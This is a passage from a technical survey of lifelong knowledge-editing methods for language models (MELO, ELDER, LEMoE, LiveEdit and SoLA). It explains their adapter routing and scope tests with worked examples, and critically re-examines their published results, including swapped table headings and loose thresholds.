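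The index groups keys into clusters. Each cluster has a centre, a radius and a label, which is the answer that its edits request. When a new edit arrives, MELO measures the distance *d* from its key to the nearest centre. Let *R* be that cluster's radius and *R₀* the radius that new clusters start with. The rules resemble those for GRACE's radii:

- **Add:** if *d* is greater than *R + R₀*, the new key starts a cluster of its own with radius *R₀*.
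- **Expand:** if *d* is smaller and the labels agree, the key joins the existing cluster, which grows to cover it.
- **Conflict:** if *d* is smaller and the labels differ, the existing cluster shrinks and the new key starts another. Each gets a radius of *d*/2, so the two touch without overlapping.

Suppose that *R₀* is 75 and the index holds one cluster, also with a radius of 75. A new key 120 from the cluster's centre is close enough to affect it, because 120 is less than 75 + 75 = 150. If the new edit has the same answer as the cluster, the cluster expands, and would need a radius of at least 120 if its centre stayed fixed. If the answer is different, the old cluster's radius shrinks from 75 to 60 and the new cluster also gets a radius of 60. A key 160 away is beyond the limit of 150, so it starts its own cluster with a radius of 75, whatever its answer.

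MELO updates a cluster's centre as keys join, which can later lead it to select the wrong slice (see "SoLA: one frozen adapter for each edit, and how an edit is removed").

Halving the distance makes sense for two different questions with similar hidden states, but it does not work when the answer to the same question changes, such as when a new prime minister takes office. The new key is then identical to the old one. If the old key is also the cluster's centre, *d* is 0 and both clusters would have a radius of 0. The system has to replace the old entry for the latest answer to override the earlier one.

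### Lookup and the zero adapter

For a new input, MELO takes the last token's hidden state as the query and finds the nearest cluster centre. If the query lies within that cluster's radius, MELO looks up the slice number stored with the cluster's edits and uses that slice. Otherwise, it uses an adapter whose matrices contain only zeros. *BAx* is then zero, so the layer gives exactly the base model's output, however many edits have been made.

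A server usually processes several users' inputs together, and some may match an edit while others do not. The zero adapter also lets all of them go through the same computation, with different matrices.

As in GRACE, a conflict can stop an edit from applying to some rewordings. In the example above, a rewording that lies 70 from the first cluster's centre gets the slice before the conflict. Afterwards it gets the base model's outdated answer, because the index no longer maps it to the slice, although the slice itself is unchanged.

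MELO's test can fail at either of two stages. A query can fall outside every cluster when it should match one, or it can match the wrong cluster and activate an adapter block trained for other edits. The second error can be worse for users, because that block may produce an answer that neither the base model nor the right edit would have given.

### Results on three small models

Yu and colleagues used the three settings that Hartvigsen and colleagues designed for GRACE, with the same models: BERT (110 million parameters), T5-Small (60 million) and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion). The 238 machine-written biographies in the Hallucination setting contain 592 already accurate sentences, which editing should leave unchanged.

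| Model and test | Unedited | GRACE | MELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, edited court cases (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| BERT, older court cases (accuracy) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| T5-Small, ZsRE edits (F1) | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| T5-Small, other questions (F1) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT2-XL, corrected sentences (perplexity) | 132.7 | 7.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT2-XL, web text (perplexity) | 15.98 | 15.84 | 17.45 |
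| GPT2-XL, already accurate sentences (perplexity) | 8.7 | 10.00 | 2.66 |

*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* reprints MELO's scores but appears to swap the headings for edited and unedited data. Its GRACE scores are the reverse of those in Hartvigsen and colleagues' paper. The table here follows the original order.

Plain LoRA did worse on the edits than the unedited model in all three settings, so the same kind of adapter works far better with slices and an index. This comparison does not show how much each contributes.

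MELO's largest advantage over GRACE is on the corrected sentences. Its perplexity of 1.04 means the model gives each correct token a probability of about 96% on average, whereas GRACE's 7.14 corresponds to about 14%. GRACE is at a disadvantage here because it has only one vector to guide each sentence. MELO can therefore store long answers almost word for word, but its perplexity on these sentences doesn't measure whether the model can use the facts in other sentences.

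As with GRACE, any change in the scores on unrelated text means that some inputs matched an edit by mistake. On older court cases, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.96, a difference of roughly 30 of the 914 documents. On web text, perplexity rose by about 9%. On ZsRE's unrelated questions, the score stayed at 0.72 after editing, so there is no sign of interference.

More surprisingly, MELO's perplexity on the already accurate sentences is far lower than the unedited model's. Most likely, many of these sentences matched edits from the same biography, and the adapter had learned enough about the article's style and subject to predict them. Under the strict definition of locality, these inputs are out of scope and their outputs should have stayed the same, though people may welcome the improvement. If lower perplexity is scored as better, this spillover counts as a success.

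Several of the baselines in Yu and colleagues' comparison also need careful interpretation, because many of their scores match those Hartvigsen and colleagues had already published. These include the scores listed under SERAC, which are actually Defer's and so are not evidence about SERAC.

All three base models date from 2018 and 2019, and even the largest is small by current standards. The results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that an index could make LoRA usable for a long series of edits, but not that the same index works on newer models. Li and colleagues got considerably lower scores for MELO on LLaMA2-7B, and Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *LadderEdit* that MELO's scores on newer models declined as edits accumulated (see "How the systems are tested and why their scores disagree"). The MELO group has since extended the approach to models that handle images,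 including text-to-image models, in *Multi-MELO* (2025).

### Speed and storage

Yu and colleagues report that MELO needs the least computation and has the fewest trainable parameters of the editors they compared, including GRACE. They ran all their experiments on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. MELO should edit faster than GRACE partly because the edits in a batch share one round of training, whereas GRACE trains a value for each new entry separately. This advantage disappears if each correction has to take effect as soon as it arrives.

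Published timings for GRACE vary so much that any comparison of speed depends on the implementation. Hartvigsen and colleagues report 0.13 seconds per edit on GPT2-XL, while Li and colleagues report 13.56 seconds on the same model with different edits. GRACE trains for 100 steps per edit, so the first figure implies 1.3 milliseconds per step, which is implausibly fast for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The 0.13 seconds may be the time for a single step.

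Yu and colleagues count 0.12 million parameters of storage for 1,000 edits, or 120 per edit. The count is this low only because edits share slices. A single rank-1 adapter on the T5 matrix that GRACE modifies has 1,536 parameters, so 0.12 million would be enough for about 78 such adapters.

The count cannot include the index. Even in T5-Small, a hidden state has 512 numbers, so 1,000 keys take up at least 512,000, more than four times as many as the adapter. Leaving the keys out is reasonable when measuring how much an editor has to train, since keys need no training, but the index matters more than the adapter for memory use.

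Whether MELO trains fewer parameters than GRACE also depends on the model and the edits. GRACE learned only 70,281 parameters for its 1,000 ZsRE edits on T5-Small, because many edits shared an entry. On GPT2-XL, Li and colleagues counted 6.4 million parameters for 1,000 GRACE edits. MELO's 0.12 million lies between the two.

### What the ablations show

Yu and colleagues varied the initial radius, the layer that supplies the keys, and the rank. Larger initial radii led to more conflicts and more forgotten edits, because two keys with different answers conflict when the distance between them is less than twice the initial radius. For example, two such keys 120 apart conflict if the initial radius is 75, since the limit is then 150. With an initial radius of 30, the limit is 60 and each key keeps its own cluster unchanged.

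A conflict can make MELO forget an earlier edit by shrinking its cluster's radius. For example, an edit at distance 70 from a cluster's centre might have joined that cluster because it had the same answer. If a conflict later reduces the radius to 60, the edit's own question no longer matches. Unlike in catastrophic forgetting, the weights still contain the answer. The loss is also harder to notice, because checking that old slices are unchanged would find nothing wrong. With an initial radius of 30, the edit would have started its own cluster and would not have been forgotten, but that cluster would have covered fewer rewordings. The choice of radius therefore involves a trade-off between edits as well as between generalization and locality.

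No single radius suits every model. Yu and colleagues use values from 1 to 75, probably because distances depend on the size of a model's hidden states. If every hidden state were twice as long, every distance would double, and so would the radius needed. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) criticize GRACE's radius for this reason in *HoReN*, and the criticism applies equally to MELO's. Anyone who applies MELO to a new model therefore has to find a suitable radius by testing on examples of rewordings and unrelated inputs.

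Taking keys from the first layer damaged locality. At that depth, the last token's hidden state can reflect little of the rest of the sentence. Many questions end in a question mark, so unrelated questions can have very similar keys. In a later layer, the hidden state can combine more of the words into a representation of what the question is about.

Changing the rank, by contrast, did not affect locality. This is expected if the index is responsible for locality, because an input that matches no cluster gets the zero adapter whether the slices have rank 1 or rank 100. A higher rank can help a slice store more difficult answers, but it cannot correct a wrong match.

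Li and colleagues criticize the clusters' hard boundaries. Two rewordings of a question can have nearly identical hidden states but lie on opposite sides of a boundary, so one gets the edit's adapter and the other gets a different adapter or none. The boundaries depend on a distance measure and radius that people set by hand, and nothing in MELO's training moves rewordings to the same side.

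## ELDER: a small shared set of adapters chosen by a trained router

*Enhance Lifelong Model Editing with Continuous Data-Adapter Association* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) introduces ELDER, a system designed to avoid MELO's hard cluster boundaries, which can give two nearly identical rewordings different adapters. ELDER replaces the clusters with small trained networks called routers, which choose a mixture of adapters for each input from a set of 24 shared by all edits.

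### How the routers mix adapters

ELDER places four adapters of rank 8 and one router in each of six layers. Like GRACE and MELO, it represents an input by the hidden state *x* of its last token. The router is a matrix *Wᵣ* with four rows, one for each adapter, and it computes the scores

*s(x) = softmax(Wᵣx)*

The softmax function turns the four numbers in *Wᵣx* into positive scores that add up to 1. ELDER keeps the two adapters with the highest scores. If these are adapters *i* and *j*, the layer computes

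*y = W₀v + b + sᵢ(x)BᵢAᵢv + sⱼ(x)BⱼAⱼv*

where *v* is the vector that enters the layer's frozen matrix *W₀* for a given token, and *b* is the layer's original bias. Every token of the input gets the same two adapters with the same weights, because the whole sentence concerns one fact.

For example, if *Wᵣx* is (2, 1, 0, 0), the scores are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The layer applies adapter 1 with weight 0.61 and adapter 2 with weight 0.22. A rewording that gives (1.9, 1.1, 0, 0) gets the same two adapters with weights 0.57 and 0.26, so the adapters' contribution changes only a little.

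This association between inputs and adapters is only partly continuous, although Li and colleagues describe it as continuous. The weights change smoothly, but when the third-highest score overtakes the second-highest, ELDER abruptly replaces one of the top two adapters. This jump is usually smaller than in MELO, since the layer's other adapter stays in use and the other five layers may not change.

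### Teaching the routers a combination for each edit

Nothing so far makes different edits use different adapters. Before training, ELDER therefore assigns each edit a random combination of two adapters in each layer, 12 in all. Edits with the same answer get the same combination, and edits with different answers get different ones. The routers then learn these assignments through an additional loss:

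*guidance loss = −Σ log s*

The sum runs over the scores of the 12 assigned adapters. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the edit's answer plus 0.01 times the guidance loss.

If a router scores all four adapters equally, each score is 0.25 and the guidance loss over six layers is 16.6. The lowest possible loss is 8.3, when every assigned adapter scores 0.5. The guidance loss is multiplied by 0.01, so these two cases differ by only 0.08. The guidance is therefore weak while the model still gets the answer wrong, and it matters more once the ordinary loss is close to zero.

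The assignments contain no information about meaning. Two questions about British office-holders get unrelated combinations if their answers differ, while two unrelated questions get the same combination if the answer to both is "French". Li and colleagues rely on the routers to give rewordings of an edited question the same combination as the original, since their hidden states should be similar.

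Removing the guidance loss lowered generalization by three to six percentage points. Replacing it with a load-balancing loss, which pushes routers to use all adapters equally often, lowered generalization more. On CounterFact, it fell from about 91% to 75.49% on GPT2-XL and 77.94% on LLaMA2-7B. Load balancing is common in large models that route each token separately, but ELDER trains on four edits at a time, too few to usefully estimate how often each adapter is used.

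### A scope test that should accept everything

ELDER's scope test reuses the routers' choices. Before an input reaches the first layer with adapters, ELDER runs all six routers and writes their choices as a 24-bit code, with a 1 for each chosen adapter. The layer in the example above contributes 1100. ELDER then counts the positions in which this code differs from each stored edit's code. If the nearest stored code differs in fewer than 12 positions, the adapters act on the input. Otherwise, the base model handles it alone. The code is meant to reflect what a question is about and leave out irrelevant details such as its format.

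The threshold of 12 bits casts doubt on this test because it equals the average distance between two unrelated codes. Each layer uses two of four adapters, which gives six possible choices per layer and 6⁶ = 46,656 possible codes over six layers. Compared with any given choice in a layer, one of the six is identical, four share one adapter and differ in 2 bits, and one shares neither adapter and differs in 4 bits. The average difference is therefore 2 bits per layer, or 12 bits over six layers.

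Around any given code, the number of codes within 4 bits is

*1 + 24 + 246 = 271*

The 24 codes at a distance of 2 differ by one adapter in one layer. Of the 246 at a distance of 4, six replace both adapters in one layer, and 240 replace one adapter in each of two layers. A single stored code thus has 0.6% of all codes within 4 bits of it. With 1,000 random edit codes, the chance that an input's code is more than 4 bits from all of them is about

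*(1 − 271/46,656)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003*

So about 99.7% of all possible codes lie within 4 bits of some edit, and the actual threshold is much looser than 4. Any given code differs from 16,710 codes, or 36% of the total, in fewer than 12 positions. Ten random edits would cover about 99% of the codes, and thirty would leave fewer than two in a million uncovered. After 1,000 edits, the test should send almost no inputs to the base model.

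Li and colleagues nevertheless report that the model kept its general abilities, and they attribute this to the scope test. LLaMA2-7B's average score on eight general tasks was 32.1 before editing, 32.3 after 1,000 ZsRE edits and 31.5 after 1,000 CounterFact edits. The corresponding scores for GPT2-XL were 30.2, 30.1 and 30.5. Models edited with plain LoRA lost most of these abilities.

The single-task scores show that ELDER did not leave every general-task input to the base model. After the ZsRE edits, LLaMA2-7B's score for recognizing names in text fell from 14.7 to 9.7, while its accuracy at classifying sentiment rose from 52.6% to 57.7%. These changes almost cancel out in the average. In the SERAC and GRACE runs, the name-recognition score stayed at 14.7.

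Li and colleagues don't reconcile the count with the reported retention in the paper or its appendix. In the appendix, they say only that they tried thresholds of 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 and chose among them by retention. Retention alone could hardly have led them to 12, because a threshold of 0 sends every input, including the edited questions, to the base model. They also plot the codes on a two-dimensional map, where twenty unrelated questions lie apart from five edits and their rewordings. But about 11% of all codes would be at least 12 bits away from each of five random codes, so this map can't show what happens with 1,000.

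One possible explanation is that the adapters act on nearly everything but do little harm to tasks that look nothing like the edits. Another is that the routers don't follow the random assignments closely, which is plausible because removing the guidance loss has little effect. For any given input code, 29,946 codes lie at least 12 bits away, so the routers could fit 1,000 distinct edit codes into one region far from it. In that case, the test might mainly recognize inputs that resemble short factual questions, and it would be of little use for distinguishing edited questions from unedited ones. The published algorithm may also differ from the program that produced the results. Counting the general-task inputs that reached the base model would help to decide between these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report that number or measure locality on questions close to the edits.

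Re-runs of ELDER by other groups give mixed evidence. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* includes ELDER in the table whose headings appear to be swapped. If they are, accuracy on older court cases fell from 0.99 before editing to 0.89 after, while T5's score on unrelated questions stayed at 0.72. For *LadderEdit*, Yu and colleagues measured ELDER's locality on LLaMA-3-8B with ZsRE and found that it fell from 0.93 after 100 edits to 0.86 after 2,000, while GRACE's stayed at 1.00. One would expect such a slow decline if shared adapters act on most inputs and gradually change.

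### Results after 1,000 edits and beyond

On the edits and their rewordings, ELDER's own results are strong. The table gives percentages after 1,000 edits.

| Base model and edits | Reliability | Generalization | Generalization without guidance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ZsRE | 97.47 | 96.08 | 92.49 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ZsRE | 93.96 | 90.21 | 87.19 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 94.65 | 91.26 | 87.57 |
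| LLaMA2-7B, CounterFact | 95.07 | 90.79 | 85.20 |

Generalization is at most five points below reliability, so the routers seem to treat most rewordings like the original questions. How hard this test was is unclear, because the training data may have included some of the rewordings. Li and colleagues write that they split "the edits and their rephrasings into two groups", one for editing and one for testing.

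If the scope test accepts nearly everything, it also makes these scores easier to achieve. A rewording can't miss its edit by falling outside a boundary, as it can in GRACE and MELO, so the only remaining risk is that the routers mix the wrong adapters.

Editing took about two seconds per edit on either model, and inference on LLaMA2-7B was 3% slower than without ELDER. Li and colleagues report 3.2 million trainable parameters for GPT2-XL and 1.6 million for LLaMA2-7B, but these are probably swapped. Excluding the routers, twenty-four adapters of rank 8 have about 1.5 million parameters on GPT2-XL's edited matrices and 2.9 million on LLaMA2-7B's, which are larger.

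The number of adapter parameters in ELDER does not grow with the number of edits, and each edit adds only a 24-bit (3-byte) code. Li and colleagues continued editing LLaMA2-7B up to 4,000 ZsRE edits and found that ELDER's reliability, averaged over five runs, remained high, while GRACE needed more and more parameters. Putting adapters in more layers made ELDER more stable over long sequences of edits.

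In the re-run for *LadderEdit*, however, ELDER's reliability on LLaMA-3-8B fell from 0.78 after 100 ZsRE edits to 0.61 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 2,000. Generalization was about five points lower each time. On WikiBigEdit with Qwen2.5-7B, Yu and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.54 after 10,000 edits and 0.41 after 50,000. At 50,000 edits, ELDER's standard setup would not have enough codes to give every edit its own, unless many edits had the same answer. The section "How the systems are tested and why their scores disagree" discusses why such re-runs can differ so much from the original results.

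### How much the edits interfere

ELDER gives each edit its own combination of adapters, but the adapters themselves are shared between edits. With random assignments, each adapter serves about half of all edits, and two edits share an average of one adapter per layer. The chance that they share none in any layer is 1 in 46,656. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* criticizes ELDER for this sharing, because training on a new edit changes weights that earlier edits depend on.

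The toy layer from the first section shows how much protection partial sharing gives. There, the prime minister question, at (1, 0), needs +1 and the chancellor question, at (0.8, 0.6), needs −1. Suppose that the first edit uses adapters 1 and 2 and the second uses adapters 2 and 3, always with weights of 0.5. As before, *B* is fixed at 1 and every *A* starts at zero. Training on the first edit gives

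*A₁ = A₂* = (1, 0)

and the prime minister question gets +1. Training on the second edit changes adapters 2 and 3, and adapter 2 becomes

*A₂* = (1, 0) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, −0.84)

The output for the prime minister question is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.12) = 0.44. The sign is still right, whereas a single shared adapter gave −0.44 and fully separate adapters kept the output at +1. But if a third edit uses adapters 1 and 4, has the hidden state (0.8, −0.6) and also needs an output of −1, the first component of *A₁* drops to −0.12 too. The output for the prime minister question then falls to −0.12, and the first edit is lost. In this example, sharing only some of the adapters delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so its edits can overlap less, but it also has to hold many more edits.

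Routers are also subject to forgetting. They keep training on each new edit, so an early question may no longer get the adapters trained on its answer. *LEMoE* (Wang and Li, 2024) provides the clearest measurement of this problem, using Wang and Li's earlier system, MEMoE, which has a similar design with shared experts. An expert is a small network that handles some of the inputs, and ELDER's adapters are low-rank experts. MEMoE adds a few experts to one layer and trains all of them on every batch. Its router uses the named entities in a question, such as "United States", to send questions about the same things to the same expert.

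Wang and Li made 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA2-7B in 100 batches, using four experts with a conventional router. The model answered almost all of each batch's questions correctly immediately after that batch, but after the last batch, overall reliability was only about 60%, and some of the earliest batches scored close to zero. Many questions also went to a different expert in testing than in training. This hardly happened when the experts learned all 1,000 edits at once, so sequential training must be the cause. Shuffling the order of the edits changed the final score by more than 20 points, which is more than the difference between many published methods.

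### Separate experts in LEMoE and LiveEdit

Wang and Li responded with LEMoE, which adds a new expert for each batch and freezes all earlier ones. Each expert has a key *kᵢ*, which LEMoE also freezes after the batch. For a new input, LEMoE averages the token embeddings, passes the average through a small trained network to get a vector *v*, and chooses the expert with the largest product *kᵢ · v*. The small network continues to change with later batches, so the routing can still drift even though the keys are frozen.

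LEMoE also uses a clustering algorithm to group similar edits into the same batch. This makes the batches easier to tell apart but requires knowing the edits in advance. Without the grouping, reliability fell from 0.82 to 0.78 and generalization from 0.59 to 0.55. Using a conventional router lowered them more, to 0.70 and 0.43.

Between 1,000 and 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA2-7B, LEMoE's reliability fell from 0.80 to 0.70 and its generalization from 0.60 to 0.48. The experiments used only five experts, so the 1,000 edits came in five batches of 200, a much easier schedule than the 100 batches in the test of the shared design. LEMoE had so few experts because each is a full feed-forward block, which needs far more memory than a low-rank adapter. A block the size of the original in LLaMA2-7B has about 135 million parameters, more than 40 times as many as all of ELDER's adapters and routers combined.

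LEMoE has no scope test, since its formula routes every input to some expert. Its locality in these experiments was still 1.00, so the experts must have left the answers to the unrelated questions unchanged. This supports the idea that ELDER's adapters might also act on general tasks without doing much harm, and it means that good locality on distant questions is not evidence of a working scope test.

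*Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiveEdit, which edits models that answer questions about images. For each edit, a generator network trained in advance produces a separate low-rank expert in one step from the model's hidden states, without training the expert on that edit. Like SERAC's networks, the generator must be trained on example edits.

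LiveEdit chooses experts in two stages. The first extracts the visual features relevant to the question and compares them with those of each stored edit. An expert passes only if the input is more similar to its edit than to a "sentinel", a learned stand-in for an irrelevant image. The sentinel's features depend on the question, so the threshold adapts to each input and nobody has to set it by hand.

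The second stage compares the texts. If *uᵢ* is the similarity between the question and the text of edit *i*, that edit's expert gets the weight

*wᵢ = σ(uᵢ) × exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)*

where *σ* is the logistic function and the sum runs over all experts that passed the first stage. The fraction is a softmax, as in ELDER's routers, and on its own it would always distribute a total weight of 1, even among irrelevant experts. The factor *σ(uᵢ)* allows all the weights to be small. If two experts pass the visual stage but both have a text similarity of −3, the softmax gives each 0.5, and the full formula gives each about 0.02.

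This factor mattered for locality. Chen and colleagues made 1,000 edits to BLIP2-OPT, a vision-language model with 2.7 billion parameters. When they removed the loss that trains the absolute weights, locality on questions with images fell from 97.38% to 76.93%. When they simply averaged the experts that had passed the visual stage, it was 75.66%.

After 1,000 edits to LLaVA-V1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, LiveEdit's reliability was 92.93%. Its generalization was 90.16% for reworded questions and 84.30% for changed images, and its locality on questions with images was 96.43%. In the same test, an adapted version of LEMoE had a reliability of 30.80% and a locality of 46.23%. Chen and colleagues blame LEMoE's routing and its tendency to overfit each batch. The difference in locality also shows how much LEMoE's perfect scores on text depended on the questions, although adapting LEMoE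 to images may also have weakened it.

### Storage and the choice between shared and separate adapters

Separate adapters protect earlier edits, but the storage they need grows with each new edit. In the *LadderEdit* experiments, 10,000 separate adapters for LLaMA-3-8B took up 100.93 gigabytes. That is about 10 megabytes per edit, whereas ELDER's entire set for LLaMA2-7B would need about 6 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Part of this gap comes from the large adapters used in those experiments, but only a shared set stays the same size as edits accumulate.

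In the same experiments, separate adapters had a reliability of 0.95 and a generalization of 0.91 after 1,000 ZsRE edits, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for ELDER. This comparison overstates the benefit of separation, because Yu and colleagues specified which edit each test question belonged to, while ELDER relied on its own routers. In actual use, a system with separate adapters would have to find the right one among thousands, and each mistake would lower its scores.

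## SoLA: one frozen adapter for each edit, and how an edit is removed

Haihua Luo, Xuming Ran and colleagues introduced SoLA in March 2026 in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*. SoLA finds the right adapter using a list of hidden states that never change once stored. Users can withdraw an edit by deleting its entry in the list, which is what "reversible" in the title means.

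### Frozen adapters and frozen keys

For each edit task, SoLA trains a new adapter of rank 4 while the base model and all earlier adapters stay frozen. A task can contain several questions, and each question's key is the hidden state of its last token. The index links all of these keys to the task's adapter. After training, SoLA permanently freezes the adapter and the keys.

When a new input arrives, SoLA computes a query at the first edited layer and measures the distance *d* to the nearest key:

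- if *d* < 0.01, the adapter linked to that key acts on the input
- otherwise, the base model handles the input alone

SoLA makes this choice once, at the first edited layer, and reuses it at the other edited layers. This is sensible because an adapter in the first layer changes the hidden states that reach the later ones, so separate lookups there could give different results. The query at the first layer depends only on frozen weights, so an exact repeat of an edited question always has a distance of 0 from its own key, however many edits have followed.

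Luo and colleagues present this as an advance over MELO and ELDER, which they say need an auxiliary routing network. ELDER does train routers, but MELO uses a plain lookup, done once in an earlier layer for all the layers with adapters. GRACE already did its lookup inside the layer it edits. SoLA combines MELO's single lookup with GRACE's placement, doing the lookup inside the first edited layer and using the result in the other edited layers too.

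### How moving cluster centres cause wrong matches

SoLA freezes its keys to avoid a problem with MELO's clusters (see "MELO: clusters of stored edits that switch adapter blocks on"). A cluster's centre is the average of its keys, so it moves whenever a key is added. MELO finds the nearest centre first, then the nearest key within that cluster. When centres move, a question can be matched to the wrong cluster even though its own key and adapter block haven't changed.

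Suppose all keys lie on a line and the initial radius is 60. Cluster A, for the answer "French", has one key at 0. Cluster B, for "English", has its centre at 100 and a radius of 60. A "French" edit arrives at 45, which is closer to A, so it joins A and A's centre moves to 22.5. Another "French" edit arrives at −90, which is still close enough to join, and A's centre moves to −15. The question at 45 is now 60 from A's centre but 55 from B's, within B's radius, so MELO will answer it with a block trained on an "English" edit.

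Luo and colleagues tested for this effect in BERT on the SCOTUS court cases. They ran MELO with different cluster radii, which changed how often the centres moved, and counted the cases in which MELO retrieved a different adapter from the one it had assigned during editing. When the centres moved more often, these mismatches increased and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited cases.

The mismatch count is direct evidence that MELO picks wrong adapters, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Changing the radius also affects how often clusters conflict, and Yu and colleagues designed MELO to delete earlier edits left outside a cluster when a conflict shrinks it. A cleaner test would keep the radius constant and compare moving centres with fixed ones. Luo and colleagues also blame repeated training of the adapters, but MELO trains each block on only one batch.

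Keys can also become outdated if the method for computing them changes. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes an editor that avoids this by compressing its keys with a fixed random matrix. A learned matrix would change as new edits arrived, and the stored keys would no longer match.

### What a threshold of 0.01 means for rewordings

Luo and colleagues don't specify which distance they use. If it is Euclidean distance, as in GRACE and MELO, then 0.01 is extremely tight, and SoLA would match little more than exact repeats. The starting radii in the main GRACE and MELO experiments ranged from 0.5 to 75, which is 50 to 7,500 times as large.

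In the toy layer from the first section, the prime minister question has its key at (1, 0). Two rewordings have hidden states (0.9, 0.2) and (1, −0.4), which are 0.224 and 0.4 from the key. GRACE accepted the first rewording even after the chancellor edit had shrunk the radius, but SoLA would reject both and return the outdated answer.

The distance might instead be cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A threshold of 0.01 then allows an angle of about 8 degrees. The two toy rewordings would still fall outside the threshold, with distances of 0.024 and 0.072. In a real model, how strict this threshold is depends on how much the hidden states vary in direction.

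A larger threshold might not help. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) measured last-token distances in CodeLlama, a model for writing code. The distances from an edited request to its rewordings overlapped heavily with the distances to requests whose answers should not change, so a fixed radius could hardly separate them. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) found that new rewordings typically lie farther from an edit than those used in training, while new irrelevant prompts lie closer. Even *ALOE* (2026), which calibrates a separate gate for each edit, reports generalization of only 0.217 to 0.472, because its gates rarely open for distant rewordings.

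Luo and colleagues report no separate accuracy on rewordings, although Yu and colleagues do, giving 0.97 for MELO and 0.94 for GRACE on ZsRE. The only evidence on rewordings for SoLA is a two-dimensional t-SNE map of five questions, in which each question lies near its rewordings. t-SNE tends to keep neighbours together but doesn't preserve distances, so the map can't show whether any rewording is within 0.01 of a key. SoLA's high score on the ZsRE edits doesn't show this either, because the rewordings in that stream are themselves edits and would each have their own key.

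### The main results, with two headings exchanged

Luo and colleagues tested SoLA in the three settings designed for GRACE. In their table, MELO scores 0.96 on edited court cases and 0.92 on unedited ones. Yu and colleagues reported the same two numbers the other way round, and the ZsRE and Hallucination scores are also reversed.

GRACE's scores show that the headings in the SoLA table are wrong. Hartvigsen and colleagues reported 0.96 on the ZsRE edits and 0.69 on unrelated questions, but the SoLA table has these two scores reversed.

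SoLA's own row has the same problem, with scores under the wrong headings. It lists an F1 score of 0.73 on the ZsRE edits and 0.99 on unrelated questions. But the unedited T5 model scores only 0.72 on those unrelated questions, and learning other facts could hardly raise that to 0.99. For the default setup, the paper's ablation tables give 0.95 on edited court cases and 0.97 on unedited ones, while the main table has these two scores the other way round. The table below puts the scores under the right headings.

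| Model and test | Unedited | ELDER | MELO | SoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, edited court cases (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| BERT, older court cases (accuracy) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| T5-Small, ZsRE edits (F1) | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| T5-Small, other questions (F1) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT2-XL, corrected sentences (perplexity) | 132.7 | 5.87 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
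| GPT2-XL, web text (perplexity) | 15.98 | 16.12 | 17.45 | 15.15 |
| GPT2-XL, already accurate sentences (perplexity) | 8.7 | 8.42 | 2.66 | 7.35 |

SoLA still has the best averages on SCOTUS and ZsRE, since exchanging two scores doesn't change their average. It leads MELO by only three points on the edited court cases and one point in each of the next three rows. Several of the other baseline scores were copied from earlier papers, and the copying introduced a further error by exchanging the SCOTUS and ZsRE scores for EWC, a method that penalizes changes to important weights.

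Luo and colleagues report that SoLA adds 0.08 million parameters on SCOTUS, but this can't be the total it stores after hundreds of separate edits. A single rank-4 adapter on the three edited BERT matrices has 3 × 4 × (3072 + 768) = 46,080 parameters, so two adapters would already exceed 0.08 million (for storage growth, see "HoReN and LadderEdit: finding and storing 50,000 edits").

### Signs that adapters act on unedited inputs

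If SoLA matched only exact repeats, its scores on unrelated inputs would equal the base model's. Its score drops slightly on older court cases, but this might be because Luo and colleagues used a slightly different base model. They started from the official BERT, which needs fine-tuning before it can classify court cases. For GPT2-XL, however, they used Hartvigsen and colleagues' model, and perplexity still changed, from 15.98 to 15.15 on web text and from 8.7 to 7.35 on already accurate sentences. Unless the two groups measured perplexity differently, some of these inputs must have activated an adapter.

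The tests on larger models had similar results. Luo and colleagues edited LLaMA-3-8B with UniEdit, a collection of facts from 25 subject areas. SoLA, MELO, ELDER and GRACE all reached a perplexity of 1.00 on the edits. On unedited text, perplexity was 144 with SoLA, 153 with MELO and 173 with ELDER, but 244 with GRACE and 246 with the baseline listed as SERAC. The paper gives no score for the unedited model, but it was probably about 245, since GRACE and SERAC nearly agree. If so, SoLA's adapters lowered it considerably. The paper counts the score of 144 as SoLA's best result, but it fails under the strict definition of locality.

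In the experiment on adapter rank, every edit to the court cases succeeded immediately after training, with both rank 4 and rank 10. After all the edits, accuracy on the edited dataset was 0.95 with rank 4 but 0.71 with rank 10. These drops are strange, because with frozen keys and adapters each edited document should still get its own adapter and the same answer as before. Luo and colleagues suggest overfitting, but an overfitted adapter gives wrong answers only on inputs it wasn't trained on. Some test documents therefore probably went through adapters trained on other documents.

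So the threshold may be much looser in practice than 0.01 suggests, perhaps because the distance isn't Euclidean. A looser threshold would help edits apply to rewordings but hurt locality. Luo and colleagues don't report how many rewordings and unrelated inputs activate an adapter, which would show how well SoLA balances the two.

### Deleting a key

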